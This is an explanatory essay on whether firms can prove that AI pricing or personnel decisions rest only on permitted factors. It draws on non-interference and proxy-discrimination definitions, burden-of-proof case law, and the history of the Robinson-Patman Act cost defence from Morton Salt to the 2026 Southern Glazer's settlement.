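# Can a Firm Prove That Its AI Decisions Rest Only on Permitted Factors?

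## What "resting only on permitted factors" means and who must prove it

Some laws allow a firm to treat people differently only for stated reasons, and make the firm prove that it had such a reason. A US wholesaler that charges a corner shop more than a supermarket chain for the same goods may defend the difference by showing that the chain costs less to supply. A US employer whose layoffs fall mainly on older workers may defend them by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Firms used to support such defences with ledgers, time studies and witnesses. They now leave many prices and personnel decisions to machine-learning models, which are programs that derive their rules from past data. The resulting rules are often too large for anyone to read. Whether a firm can still prove its case depends on what it has to prove and who loses if the proof is insufficient.

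Suppose a grocery delivery firm uses a model to set the price each customer pays for a delivered order. The law treats distance and order size, which both affect the cost of delivery, as permitted factors, and data about the customer's past spending as a forbidden factor. Postcode is harder to classify. It affects the cost of delivery, because traffic and parking differ between districts, but it is also a fairly good indicator of how much the people who live there spend.

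### Four claims a firm might make

A firm that declares its prices to rest only on permitted factors could mean any of these:

1. Past spending was not an input to the model.
2. Changing a customer's past spending, with everything else fixed, never changes the price.
3. No permitted input serves as a stand-in for past spending.
4. The difference between two customers' prices is no larger than their distances and order sizes warrant.

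The absence of an input is the easiest thing to show, since a list of the model's data fields settles it, but it establishes very little. *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* (2022) gives the usual reason: a model can often infer the missing input from others, as it can infer race from the zip code of an African-American neighbourhood. Our delivery firm might delete its spending records, train the model on old prices, and end up with a $2 surcharge in the postcodes where customers used to spend freely, because postcode now stands in for past spending. The list also doesn't show how other programs produced the inputs. If one of them turns each spending history into a "loyalty tier", the pricing model receives only the tier, yet a different history would still produce a different price.

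The second claim has an exact form, called non-interference. Write *f* for the pricing system, *p* for all the inputs other than past spending, and *d* and *d′* for any two spending records. The system has the property if

f(p, d) = f(p, d′) for all p, d, d′.

Two customers who differ only in past spending then always get the same price. A model can meet this condition even if its inputs include the forbidden data, for instance if training has given past spending a weight of zero. A model that meets the condition can also still add the $2 postcode surcharge. Postcode is part of *p*, which the equation holds fixed, so the surcharge appears on both sides.

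The remaining case is a proxy, a factor that looks permitted but carries information about a forbidden one and affects the decision for that reason. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) distinguishes a feature's capacity to act as a proxy from a model's use of that capacity, and notes that many sets of features have the capacity without being used that way. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) likewise treats causal use as generally necessary for proxy discrimination. The delivery firm needs this distinction because order size is correlated with past spending. People who place large orders this week mostly placed large ones last year, so if correlation alone made a factor a proxy, the firm could hardly use order size at all.

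*Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) formally defines a proxy as an intermediate calculation in a program whose result is strongly associated with a protected class and causally influences the output. The intermediate steps matter because several harmless inputs can form a proxy together. Applied to past spending instead of a protected class, the definition covers the $2 surcharge. It would also cover a surcharge that the firm had worked out honestly from parking times, if the districts with the worst parking happened to be the ones where people spend most. The model has the two surcharges for different reasons, which the definition's two conditions do not by themselves distinguish. This is probably the hardest of the four claims even to state precisely.

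The claim about size differs because it requires a measure of what the permitted factors justify. Suppose each extra kilometre costs the firm 40 cents, so a customer 10 km away costs $3.20 more to serve than one 2 km away. If the model charges $1 per kilometre, the distant customer pays $8 more. That gap is $4.80 too large, even though the model used only distance, with no spending data or proxy. A gap can also stay within the justified $3.20 when a forbidden factor produced most of it. This would happen if the model charged the distant customer $3 more, $1 of it for distance and $2 for heavy past spending.

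Non-interference is hard to prove mainly because it must hold for every possible customer. To show that past spending made no difference to one customer's price, the firm can keep that customer's other details fixed and run the model on every possible spending figure. If spending ranges from $0 to $10,000 in whole dollars, that takes 10,001 runs. Covering every possible customer, with 200 distances, 100 order sizes and 1,000 postcodes, takes about 200 billion runs, and real models often have many more inputs. Matching prices in a very large number of these runs still don't prove the claim, because one differing pair among the rest would refute it.

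Researchers who verify neural networks face this obstacle when they check individual fairness, which is much the same property. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) frames the task as searching the input range for a single case in which changing only a sensitive feature changes the prediction. Verifiers typically work on abstractions of the input space, such as whole intervals of values, because checking every point is infeasible. *Fairify* (2022) was needed partly because existing verifiers checked only local properties, whereas individual fairness requires checking the whole domain. The tool returns either a certificate or a violation if it finishes within its time limit.

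### Who loses when the evidence is inconclusive

A court does not ordinarily require mathematical certainty in a civil case, but it needs a rule for cases that the evidence does not settle. The plaintiff, or a government agency, must first make out a prima facie case, a showing that the other side must answer or lose. After that, much depends on the burden of proof, which covers two duties. In *Schaffer v. Weast*, O'Connor (2005) distinguished the burden of production, the obligation to come forward with evidence at a given point, from the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses if the evidence is closely balanced. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* describes the burden of persuasion as a probability threshold. If the plaintiff bears it and the court thinks the alleged event is exactly as likely as not, the defendant wins.

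In *Schaffer*, for example, the parents of a boy with learning disabilities disputed the schooling that a Maryland district had offered him and wanted the district to pay for a private school. An administrative judge found the evidence close, put the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the administrative judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence in "equipoise" and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents because they were the party seeking relief.

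O'Connor added that very few cases end with the evidence evenly balanced, so who bears the burden of proof would rarely matter. That may be true of a dispute about one child's schooling. It seems less likely to be true of a claim about everything a model would do, because months of testing can find no violation and still leave a court unsure how to interpret the result.

The party seeking relief usually bears the burden of persuasion. The chief exception is the affirmative defence, a justification that the defendant must prove even if the plaintiff's allegations are true. In *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a contractor that had managers score their staff on performance, flexibility and critical skills, then laid off 31 salaried employees, 30 of them aged 40 or over. Federal law exempts decisions "based on reasonable factors other than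 age". The Court held that the employer must both produce evidence for this exemption and persuade the court or jury that it applies. The Court assumed that some factor other than age had been at work, and the employer had to show that using this factor was reasonable. Under a similar law, a delivery firm that proved distance alone drove its prices would still have to defend the way it charged for distance.

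The burden of proof can depend on how a statute is structured. In *Cunningham v. Cornell University* (2025), a case about retirement plans, one section of the statute forbade certain transactions and another listed more than twenty exemptions. As Mann explains in *Justices clarify pleading rules for retirement-plan litigation*, the Court therefore required the defendant to plead and prove any exemption it relied on. By the same logic, if a law banned prices that depend on past spending, the customer would ordinarily have to prove that a price did, but if a law required equal prices except for differences in delivery cost, the firm would have to prove the exception.

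A fairness argument for the second arrangement is that nobody should have to prove facts that only the opponent knows. The parents in *Schaffer* relied on it, and O'Connor called it their most plausible argument. It failed because the law already gave them the school's records and a right to an independent expert evaluation. A shopper who suspects a pricing model usually has neither. On the other side, the U.S. Supreme Court conceded in *Meacham* that having to persuade makes a defence harder and costlier, and that this will sometimes change how employers behave. It answered that Congress had struck the balance and that complaints should go to Congress.

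### The Robinson-Patman Act

The Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 puts the burden of justifying price differences on the firm. It rewrote section 2 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 antitrust law that had let sellers give quantity discounts whether or not large orders saved them money. Under section 2(a), in *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, a seller may not charge purchasers different prices for commodities of like grade and quality if doing so may substantially lessen competition or injure competition with the seller, the favoured buyer or the customers of either. A proviso, the cost defence, allows price differences that make "only due allowance" for differences in the cost of making, selling or delivering the goods that result from the method or quantity in which each purchaser buys. A seller can also defend a lower price by showing that it was set in good faith to match a competitor's. Section 2(b) places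 the burden of showing justification on the person charged with a violation. If that person fails, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the Act's enforcers, may order an end to the discrimination.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Federal Trade Commission v. Morton Salt Co.* (1948) shows how this works. Morton sold its best table salt at $1.60 a case in small lots, $1.50 by the carload, and $1.35 to anyone who bought 50,000 cases in a year. Only five companies, all grocery chains, had ever bought enough to get the lowest price. Morton argued that a schedule open to everybody on equal terms could not discriminate. The Court replied that the discounts were equally available only in theory. To establish discrimination, the agency had only to prove that one purchaser had paid more than a competitor for like goods, and a reasonable possibility of harm to competition was enough to make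 that unlawful. Morton had to prove that the full amount of each discount reflected actual savings, and it had not done so even for carloads, where the saving looked obvious. A firm that runs one model on all its customers is in roughly the same position, because applying a rule uniformly does not establish which factors the rule rests on.

Justice Jackson, dissenting in part, protested that the Commission could now strike down any quantity discount it liked. He was objecting to the loose test for harm, but his complaint also applies when the accuser has little to prove at first and the defendant has much to prove in response. The same imbalance appears in *United States v. Borden Co*, a case about Chicago milk prices. Clark (1962) allowed the government to make its case from a handful of sample stores because it was attacking the dairies' whole price schedules. One of the dairies, Bowman,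 based its defence on the cost of extra services to independent shops. All five independents in the government's sample had received those services, but Bowman supplied about 2,500 independents, and it lost on this point because it had not shown that the rest received them too.

The Act is still used, though rarely. In December 2024 the FTC sued Southern Glazer's, the largest US distributor of wine and spirits, over prices to small shops that, the FTC alleged, exceeded those for large chains by far more than "any real cost efficiencies". They settled in October 2026 without an admission of wrongdoing, so no court ruled on the costs. Durbin (2026), in *FTC settles with Southern Glazer's over claim it discriminated against smaller alcohol sellers*, reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson believed the company could have justified most of the differences. According to Shanken News Daily's *Southern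 Glazer's, FTC Settlement Terms Announced* (2026), the proposed order sets up routine comparisons between sales of the same product to a chain and to a nearby independent retailer. If the gap exceeds a threshold based on operating costs in that state, or if recurring discrimination passes $5,000 in twelve months, Southern can resolve the matter by paying the independent retailer 1.5 times the total difference. An independent monitor will oversee this for six years.

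The Act's long record of cases helps show how a firm might defend an AI model's decisions, because sellers had to prove that a price difference rested on one permitted factor, cost. Their pricing rule was typically a short table of discounts. In *Morton Salt* and *Borden*, it was already clear how the sellers set their prices, but their proof still failed.

The comparison has limits. According to the FTC's guide, the Act covers commodities but not services, and it requires sales to at least two purchasers at about the same time and a reasonable possibility of injury to competition. Households that buy groceries do not compete with one another, so the Act would not ordinarily cover the delivery firm's prices. The Act also does not single out a factor, such as past spending, that sellers may not use. Under the cost defence, a seller has to account for the size of the price difference, whatever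 information it used to set it.

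## How often the cost defence was raised and won

Few sellers accused under section 2(a) tried to justify their prices by cost, and most who did were still ordered to stop. The fullest count is in Copeland's 1966 doctoral thesis, *Accounting Strategies for Defense of Discriminatory Pricing Under the Robinson-Patman Act*. The FTC issued 360 complaints under the section between September 1936 and the end of 1965. Of these, 218 ended in orders to stop the practice, 131 were dismissed or closed, and the rest were still open. Thirty-seven sellers, about one in ten, offered a cost defence, and 11 of them avoided an order.

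### The 37 cases

Copeland listed the cases one by one, noting how each ended and whether the seller's accounting was acceptable. The entries add up as follows:

| Seller's accounting | Dismissed | Ordered to stop | Consent order | Pending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 7 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Unacceptable | 4 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 19 |
| Not determined | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Case still open | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
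| Total | 11 | 21 | 4 | 1 | 37 |

Copeland set a low bar for "acceptable" accounting, applying the label if at least one technique passed at some stage of the proceedings. A seller could measure its delivery savings properly, yet those savings might cover only part of the discount. Eight of the 15 sellers with acceptable accounting still had orders issued against them, two by consent.

Four sellers won a dismissal even though their accounting failed. A case could also be dismissed if the seller showed that it had matched a competitor's price, or if there was no harm to competition. One of the four entries, for Sylvania Electric Products, is probably a mistake. Howrey (1954) described the Sylvania decision in *Price Differentials Based on Cost Differences*, a speech he gave as FTC chairman two weeks after the decision. Sylvania made about 600 types of radio tube, and a hearing examiner had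 required it to justify the price difference on each type. The Commission reversed the examiner and let Sylvania compare the total price difference with the total cost difference. Howrey counted the case as a complete success for the cost defence. Moving Sylvania to the top row gives 16 sellers with acceptable accounting, the number Copeland uses in the text of the thesis.

Standard Oil, Borden and Thomasville Chair escaped even though their accounting was rejected. Eight other sellers may have escaped because of the cost defence, but that count could be too high, since a case with acceptable accounting might have ended for some other reason. The defence therefore succeeded in at most eight of the 36 finished cases, or 22%.

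Some entries also soon went out of date. The Borden case appears to be a dispute over evaporated milk that Borden packed under other firms' labels. Copeland recorded it as dismissed in 1966, but it was still before the 5th Circuit, a federal appeals court, the next year in *The Borden Company, Petitioner, v. Federal Trade Commission, Respondent* (1967). The entry for the Chicago milk case, which the Justice Department brought separately, is a bigger problem. Copeland counted it as a success for the cost defence because the trial court had dismissed it, although the Supreme Court had ruled against the dairies in 1962.

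Of the 349 completed complaints, 38% ended without an order, compared with 31% of the completed cases that involved a cost defence. This gap doesn't show that raising the defence hurt sellers. A seller had no need to open its books if the case against it was already failing for another reason, so the sellers that did plead cost probably faced stronger cases.

The type of discount seems to have mattered. Copeland found three attempts to justify quantity discounts, which depend on the size of a single order, and some of the accounting passed in all three. For volume discounts, which depend on a buyer's total purchases over a longer period, some passed in four of ten attempts. If an order costs $12 to process whatever its size, processing adds $2.40 a case to an order for 5 cases and 24 cents a case to an order for 50. A customer that buys thousands of cases a year in small lots saves the seller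 much less. Morton's lowest salt price came from a volume discount, and Morton is among the 14 sellers in the table with rejected accounting and an order against them.

We can learn little about the defence from private suits. Between 1936 and August 1961, courts reported 85 private cases that involved section 2(a), and Copeland could find only three in which the defendant had raised the cost defence. Two of those defendants won. Defendants rarely needed the defence because a private plaintiff had to prove its own losses and usually couldn't. Defendants won 57 of the 65 cases that reached a final judgment.

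### Why Howrey called the defence "largely illusory"

Howrey said in Boston in October 1954 that the cost defence had "proved largely illusory". He counted three complete successes in formal cases since 1936 and three more cases in which a cost study justified part of the price difference. The Commission had rejected every other cost study on the public record. Howrey headed the agency that judged the studies, so his verdict carries more weight than a losing seller's complaint would. He was also arguing for change, and had already appointed a committee to look for better rules.

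He explained first that manufacturers generally knew what it cost to make a product, but few knew what it cost to sell and deliver it to one kind of customer rather than another. The accounts managers used to run the business were unsuitable for working this out, so a seller had to commission a special study of its whole operation, and the few such studies that existed had been very expensive. A firm with an AI pricing model could face a similar problem, because the logs it keeps to run the model may not record each factor's contribution to a price separately.

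There was also no settled method for such a study. Howrey recalled a case in which all buyers were entitled to a discount for paying cash. The seller wanted to compare prices after deducting the discount, while the FTC's staff wanted to compare them before. Such disagreements between sellers' accountants and the agency's often prevented any reasonable estimate of the real savings. Howrey thought that no case, with the possible exception of Sylvania, had produced principles that the next seller could rely on.

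The Commission had also come to demand a great deal of detail. According to Howrey, it sometimes wanted expenses measured by the miles a salesman travelled or the number of typed lines on an invoice. He quoted Justice Frankfurter, who had said in a Supreme Court case about vending machines that a cost study might involve "stop-watch studies" of salesmen and truck drivers. Frankfurter was explaining why a buyer should not have to prove its supplier's costs, a task that would be even harder for the buyer than for the supplier.

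Herbert Taggart, the accounting professor whom Howrey chose to lead his committee, took a more hopeful view of the same cases. A committee set up by the Attorney General had called the defence "illusory" and counted two wins, two draws and seven losses. According to Copeland, Taggart counted a defence as successful if the Commission accepted the accounting technique and the study found whatever cost differences existed, even if they were too small to justify the prices. That raised the number of wins from two to four. He then added three cases that the Commission had dismissed after seeing adequate cost figures, which brought the score to seven to seven. Copeland updated Taggart's tally to the sixteen to twenty-one mentioned above, counting unresolved cases as losses.

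Taggart's definition makes sense if the question is whether accountants can measure cost differences well enough to satisfy a regulator. A seller facing an order cares whether it can justify the whole discount. If it gives a chain $10 off each case of goods and proves a saving of $6, its accounting has worked, but the other $4 of the discount is still unlawful. The committee's stricter scoring therefore seems more useful to a firm that wants to know whether its proof will be enough.

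Copeland also found sharp disagreement about the expense of cost studies. Critics pointed to sellers that had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on studies and lost. William Warmack, who had worked as an accountant for the FTC and then as a consultant on these cases, thought that most firms could get adequate figures each year for less than the salary of a good clerk. Both could be right, because a firm that gathers the figures as it goes doesn't have to reconstruct them later under threat of an order. In the Thomasville Chair case, the Commission remarked that perhaps the most damaging fact was that the seller had made no cost study before the investigation began.

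Copeland considered a defence "workable" if its expected benefit exceeded its expected expense. By that test, a defence with a modest chance of success can be worth raising if the discount at stake is large enough. The thesis concludes that a cost defence can succeed where the price difference really is justified. That is a reasonable reading of the cases, but it is based on sellers who could afford to raise the defence.

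### Investigations that ended without a complaint

The formal cases leave out sellers who persuaded the FTC's staff before the Commission issued a complaint. Howrey acknowledged that sellers had made many informal attempts, some of which convinced the staff. In a passage that Copeland quotes, Corwin Edwards, an economist who had overseen the agency's accountants, explained that by the time the Commission issued a complaint, either the seller had offered no cost figures or the accountants had already found them unconvincing. Naturally, the Commission then rejected most of the cost defences it heard.

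Formal decisions can greatly understate how often the cost defence succeeds. Suppose 100 sellers under investigation each have a cost study, and half of the studies are sound. The staff recognise 45 of the 50 sound studies and drop those cases. The Commission then hears 5 sound studies and 50 unsound ones. If it judges them all correctly, the published success rate is 5 in 55, or 9%. Anyone reading only the formal decisions would conclude that the defence hardly ever works, even though it succeeded for all 50 sellers with sound studies.

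The success rate can also be misleadingly high. If 40 of the 50 sellers with unsound studies accept an order without contesting it, the Commission hears only 15 studies and the rate rises to a third, even though the sellers' costs are the same. Giving up was common. Edwards counted 118 orders under section 2(a) by the late 1950s, and the seller had fully used its right to contest the charge in only 25 of those cases. Twelve of the 25 offered a cost defence. Copeland concluded that sellers used the defence about half the time they could have, assuming that a seller with justified prices would always defend them. Howrey gave a reason to doubt this assumption, namely that some sellers decided against a cost defence because a study was too complex and expensive.

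Direct evidence about the informal cases is scarce because the FTC kept its files confidential. The exception is a set of summaries it sent in 1937 to Congressman Wright Patman, one of the Act's sponsors, covering investigations it had closed in the Act's first ten months. Copeland found that 58 of these investigations concerned section 2(a). In 21 of them, there was no evidence that the seller had charged different prices. Of the other 37, four ended on cost grounds alone and five ended partly on cost grounds.

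Nine in ten months is many compared with the sixteen sellers whose accounting was accepted in three decades of formal cases, and Copeland concluded that the defence had most of its effect out of public view. The comparison gives that conclusion some support, but the ten months came just after the Act passed, when few people on either side knew how to apply it. Cost was also not the leading reason investigations ended. Eleven of the 37 ended because the sales had stayed within one state, beyond the Act's reach.

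For later years there are only totals. About three quarters of the FTC's legal investigations under the Act between 1937 and 1954 led to no complaint. Copeland read this as further support for the cost defence, but the support is weak because an investigation can also end when the agency lacks evidence or has better uses for its lawyers, and the totals do not separate those cases from the ones that cost figures resolved. The success rate of the cost defence was probably higher than the formal cases suggest, but nobody can say by how much.

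### Southern Glazer's

The government brought fewer cases after the 1960s. The Department of Justice's *Report on the Robinson-Patman Act* (1977) noted that FTC actions had declined while private suits appeared to have increased. Many antitrust specialists came to regard the Act as a mistake. The free-market think tank CEI (2026) describes a long bipartisan consensus that the FTC should not enforce it aggressively. The FTC's suit against Southern Glazer's in December 2024 was the government's first under the Act in more than 20 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FTC Revives Enforcement of the Robinson-Patman Act* (2025).

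The case might have given the cost defence its first big modern test. The FTC accused the distributor of denying small shops the discounts and rebates it gave to chains such as Walmart and Kroger, sometimes when the stores were only a few blocks apart. Driving to two stores so close together probably costs about the same, but a chain might still be cheaper to supply if it took bigger deliveries or placed fewer orders. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, opposed filing the suit, but he became chairman the following month and took charge of it.

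In April 2025 a federal court refused to dismiss the case, as Durbin reports. The ruling concerned whether the complaint described a violation, so it left open whether Southern's costs explained its prices. Southern would have had to prove that at trial. MLex's *US FTC's Robinson-Patman suit against Southern Glazer's gets Oct. 2027 trial date* reports that a judge was to hear the case in October 2027, without a jury. The case settled a year before that date.

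Durbin notes that the FTC originally alleged discrimination in 33 states but its investigation did not find it in seven, so the settlement covers 26. It applies to Southern's sales to the five largest chains in those states. Southern maintained that it had never broken the law and said it expected no material changes to its pricing. The order still needed a district judge's approval when Shanken News Daily described the terms on 5 October 2026.

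The order replaces a full cost study with routine comparisons of paired sales, which the monitor can make from records that Southern must supply twice a year. Suppose a chain pays $100 a case, a nearby shop pays $112, and the state's cost-based threshold is $8 a case. If the shop bought 100 cases, the total gap is $1,200, and Southern can resolve the matter by paying the shop 1.5 times that, or $1,800. On the terms that Shanken News Daily quotes, the payment is based on the full gap, so Southern could not first deduct the $800 that falls within the threshold.

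Ferguson called the order "self-calibrating" because Southern pays only if the monitor finds that a shop paid more than a competing chain. The order also means that neither side has to argue over what each shop costs to supply. But a statewide average can be far from the cost of supplying a particular shop. A remote store that takes two cases at a time may cost far more to serve than the threshold allows, and a busy store next to the warehouse may cost far less.

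Two other recent FTC actions provide no evidence about the cost defence. The Washington Examiner's *What does Trump's antitrust enforcer have in the cards for year two?* reports that the agency sued Pepsi in January 2025 over discounts for large buyers, and that Ferguson dropped the case later that year, saying it was based on "little more than a hunch". Six days after the Southern settlement, the FTC announced changes to an agreement between the T-shirt maker Gildan and the distributor S&S. *FTC Secures Fair Pricing Protections in Action Against Major Wholesale T-Shirt Distributors* (2026) reports that the announcement disclosed no further terms.

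### Proposals to change the standard

Howrey wanted the FTC to return to an older and looser reading of the law. Before 1936, the Clayton Act allowed price differences "on account of" quantity. The FTC charged a tyre company under that law with giving Sears, Roebuck excessive discounts. It argued that a quantity discount was lawful only if it was "reasonably related to" the difference in cost and approximately no more than that difference. An appeals court held that the old law permitted quantity discounts whether or not they reflected any saving. Congress had written the cost defence into the Robinson-Patman Act while the case was still pending.

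Howrey said that people at the time took the new wording to mean roughly what the Commission had argued in the tyre case. Within a few years the Commission abandoned that approach and began to demand strict accounting proof. He thought this departed from what Congress intended, which was to let consumers benefit from cheaper ways of distributing goods while denying large buyers discounts unrelated to savings.

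In practice, the two rules would differ mainly when a seller narrowly fails to justify its full discount. A seller that gives $10 off a case and documents a saving of $9.40 falls 60 cents short under a rule that requires it to justify the full amount, but it would have a good chance under a "reasonably related" rule. A seller that can document only $4 would probably lose under either rule, and so would one with no study. Under the "reasonably related" rule, the parties could still argue about how close the saving must be to the discount. The tyre case suggests that such disputes could be lengthy, because the Commission applied its reasonable-relation test there after some 25,000 pages of testimony.

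Howrey also proposed publishing standards for cost studies, so that firms could organise their records in advance and know roughly what the agency would accept. He asked Taggart's committee whether such standards were feasible, and understood that it would probably discuss how to group customers, the uses of sampling, and the use of budgeted and actual costs. He did not expect a universal system that would give every seller a ready answer. Even so, published standards would have addressed his complaint that there were "no rules of the game". They would have helped small firms most, because those firms could least afford to lose a case in order to learn the rules.

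Others have proposed replacing or repealing the Act. The Department of Justice released two draft statutes on reform or repeal in 1975, and argued in a 1977 report that an accuser could easily establish a case while the defences were hard to prove. The Department now labels that report out of date and warns readers not to rely on it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Antitrust Modernization Commission, which Congress created, later recommended repeal. Repeal would free sellers from having to prove their costs, but it would also leave a small shop with no claim under the Act when a chain received a discount unrelated to the cost of supplying that chain.

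## What courts required of a cost study

When Howrey complained in 1954 that nobody knew the rules for a cost study, the courts had said little about them. By 1967 the Supreme Court and two federal appeals courts had each examined cost studies in detail. They agreed that a seller may rely on averages, but they did not agree on how closely an average must fit each customer.

### The Chicago milk case

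The government sued two Chicago dairies, Borden and Bowman, in 1951. By the time the Supreme Court decided the case in 1962, nobody disputed that both dairies charged grocery chains less than independent shops. The only question was whether cost differences explained the lower prices.

Borden's 1954 price list gave each shop a discount based on how much milk it took per day. Shops taking fewer than 25 units got nothing, and the discount then rose to 2%, 3% and, from 150 units, 4%. The list appeared to cover every store, but Borden had written privately to two chains, A&P and Jewel, granting them a flat 8.5% regardless of volume. A few of the larger independents got an extra 1.5 points by special arrangement, which brought them to 5.5%, the most any independent received. Bowman gave two chains 11% and its independents at most 8%.

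To defend these prices, Borden compared average costs per $100 of sales. It put the 254 stores of A&P and Jewel in one group and divided its 1,322 independent stores into four groups by volume. The costs included staff, trucks, bad debts and returned milk.

Clark, writing for the majority, found that the groups mixed unlike stores. Some of the 80 stores in the group of larger independents bought at least as much milk as a chain store, but the study used the group's lower average volume, which made them look more expensive to serve than they were. "It is like averaging one horse and one rabbit," Clark wrote. Combining the two chains widened the gap further by raising the apparent volume of the chain with the smaller stores. Borden had also assigned every independent a share of the expense of collecting cash each day, though it said only that a "large majority" of them paid in cash.

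Bowman relied on the time its drivers spent on work they did for independents but not for the chains. The drivers collected cash, waited for it, and performed optional services such as putting milk in the refrigerator and moving yesterday's cartons to the front. Bowman timed a sample of the work, estimated the total time, and divided it by the units delivered to get a standard cost per unit. It then charged that cost to all its independents, although only about two-thirds of them took the optional services daily. Clark held that Bowman had to rule out that some shops were bearing the cost of services they did not use. He suggested that if the services determined the cost, Bowman might better have used them to decide which shops got which price. As it was, an independent apparently could not earn a larger discount by declining them.

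Suppose five independent shops cost a dairy $6, $5, $5, $2 and $2 to serve for every $100 of milk, and a chain store costs $2. The independents average $4, so the dairy charges each of them $2 more than the chain store, exactly the difference in average cost. But the last two shops cost no more to serve than the chain store, so nothing justifies charging them extra. The other three cost $3 or $4 more to serve but pay only $2 more, so the last two shops subsidise them.

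If the dairy put the three expensive shops in one group and the two cheap ones in another, the averages would be $5.33 and $2, each close to the cost of every shop in its group. Such a group is a homogeneous class. Clark required its members to have "such selfsameness" that the average cost fairly indicates the cost of dealing with any one of them. They must closely resemble one another in whatever determines the costs. It is not enough for the average to suit most members, as in the example, where the average for all five shops justifies the surcharge for only three.

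Clark did not require a separate calculation for every customer. The government had conceded that a seller with very many customers could not set a different cost-based price for each. Requiring this would have made the defence useless to such sellers and kept them from passing savings on to customers.

Justice Douglas agreed with the result but wanted costs calculated store by store. He relied on a 1936 House committee report that limited the defence to cost differences traceable to the particular buyer. He would have accepted group costs if a chain had bought centrally for all its stores, because the saving would then have belonged to the chain. In Chicago, costs depended on how much milk each store took and what the driver did there. Under Douglas's approach, the two shops in the example that were cheap to serve could demand the chain's price even if the dairy had thousands of customers.

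Justice Harlan dissented. He considered the studies "much more adequate" than the majority did, and thought the trial judge had applied accepted principles in finding them conscientiously prepared and generally sufficient. He would have let the government take any remaining complaints about particular prices to the FTC, rather than send back a nearly twelve-year-old case for what would presumably be a third trial.

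The majority rejected the way the dairies grouped their customers and sent the case back. The dairies argued that their data, sorted differently, would still justify the price gap between the chains and any independent store, and the Court left that question to the trial judge.

### How accountants made a study

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Automatic Canteen Company of America v. Federal Trade Commission* (1953) describes the special studies that sellers had to make because their ordinary books lacked the necessary figures. Automatic Canteen, which operated about 230,000 vending machines, had bought sweets for as much as 33% less than other buyers paid. The FTC wanted it to produce evidence of its suppliers' costs. The Court refused to put that burden on a buyer, partly because it might have required a new study of each of about 80 suppliers.

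The Court's remarks about cost studies were therefore background to its ruling, but they describe the agency's practice at the time. An accountant might time salesmen and drivers and count a seller's invoices, and sometimes the entries on each invoice. Neither estimates nor general knowledge of the trade satisfied the FTC, and it gave expert testimony little weight unless an analysis of actual costs supported it.

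An accountant had to sort the customers into groups, assign each group the expenses that clearly belonged to it, and then divide the shared expenses. In its study, Borden assigned the cost of a driver's time at a store to that store and divided some clerical expenses between chains and independents. It spread the remaining costs by number of stops, number of stores or volume of milk.

The choice of method can determine the result, as in the Second Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Standard Motor Products Inc* (1967). Standard sold replacement car parts and gave its customers catalogues. It divided the fixed cost of composing the catalogues and preparing the presses equally among customers, because each needed at least one copy. The FTC wanted to divide that cost according to the number of copies each customer received, which Standard assumed was proportional to purchases.

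Suppose the fixed cost is $10,000 and 100 customers buy a total of $500,000 of parts. Under Standard's method, each customer's share is $100. That is 10% of sales to a customer who buys $1,000 of parts, but 0.5% of sales to one who buys $20,000. Under the FTC's method, the cost is 2% of sales for both, so it can't justify any difference in price. Both methods divide the same total expense, and neither contains an arithmetic error.

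With the catalogue costs reallocated, Standard's study no longer justified some of its rebates. The Second Circuit doubted that this was a good reason to reject the study. The FTC had apparently not found Standard's method irrational or contrary to accounting principles, and its own accounting witness had said only that another method would have been "more proper". The court thought the defence could become illusory if the FTC could reject a reasonable method merely because it preferred another.

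### Three studies that fared better

Sylvania, a maker of radio tubes, won its case in 1954 by comparing total costs with total prices across some 600 types of tube. The Federal Trade Commission (1955) published figures showing that the result was close. Sylvania's distributors paid an average of 55.68 cents a tube in 1948. They would have paid 40.03 cents at the price Sylvania gave Philco, a radio manufacturer. Sylvania had to justify the difference of 15.65 cents, and it calculated that serving Philco saved 16.12 cents a tube.

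The Commission accepted an average across the tubes because a distributor had to stock the whole line. Each socket in a radio took one type of tube, so the distributor could not steer customers towards the types with the best margins. The largest price gaps were on the types in least demand, and nobody had shown that the unevenness affected competition. If a distributor bought roughly the same mix as everyone else, an overcharge on one type would be offset by an undercharge on another. Borden had averaged across customers, so an independent shop in Chicago had no similar way to recover an overcharge. Howrey warned in a concurring opinion that the answer might differ in a market where buyers chose items individually.

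Standard Motor Products had a harder task because its rebates depended on each customer's annual purchases. By 1964 they rose from 4% on purchases below $3,000 to 17% on purchases of $25,000 or more. The FTC objected that many customers' costs were far from the average for their class. It calculated how many customers had costs closer to the average of some other class:

| Annual purchases | Customers closer to another class's average | Average selling cost |
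|---|---|---|
| Below $3,000 | 29.9% | 29.51% |
| $3,000–5,999 | 54.2% | 16.11% |
| $6,000–9,999 | 70.1% | 12.89% |
| $10,000–24,999 | 67.2% | 9.41% |
| $25,000–39,999 | 70.6% | 7.58% |
| $40,000 and over | 37.5% | 7.21% |

How damning these figures look depends heavily on how close together the class averages are. A customer in the $25,000–39,999 class counts as well placed only if its cost is between about 7.4% and 8.5%, because outside that range its cost is closer to a neighbouring class's average. A customer in the lowest class counts as well placed at any cost above about 22.8%. Standard could have improved its score by merging classes, but customers would then have differed more from their class average. The Second Circuit noticed this conflict and asked the FTC for a more careful analysis.

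The court refused to enforce the FTC's order. The agency had rejected Standard's classes without suggesting a workable alternative or considering whether other sellers could meet its requirements. It also had not compared the unfairness of the rebates with that of a single price, under which customers who cost less to serve would probably subsidise the others even more than they did under the rebates. Standard had also offered evidence that customers often moved between classes, or between high and low costs, from one year to the next. A customer's average cost over several years might therefore be closer to its class's average than its cost in a single year was.

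The court read *Borden* narrowly. The dairies in that case had grouped stores by ownership even though their costs varied largely with volume, whereas Standard had grouped its customers by volume. But the court did not declare Standard's study sufficient, and it left the FTC free to start a new proceeding.

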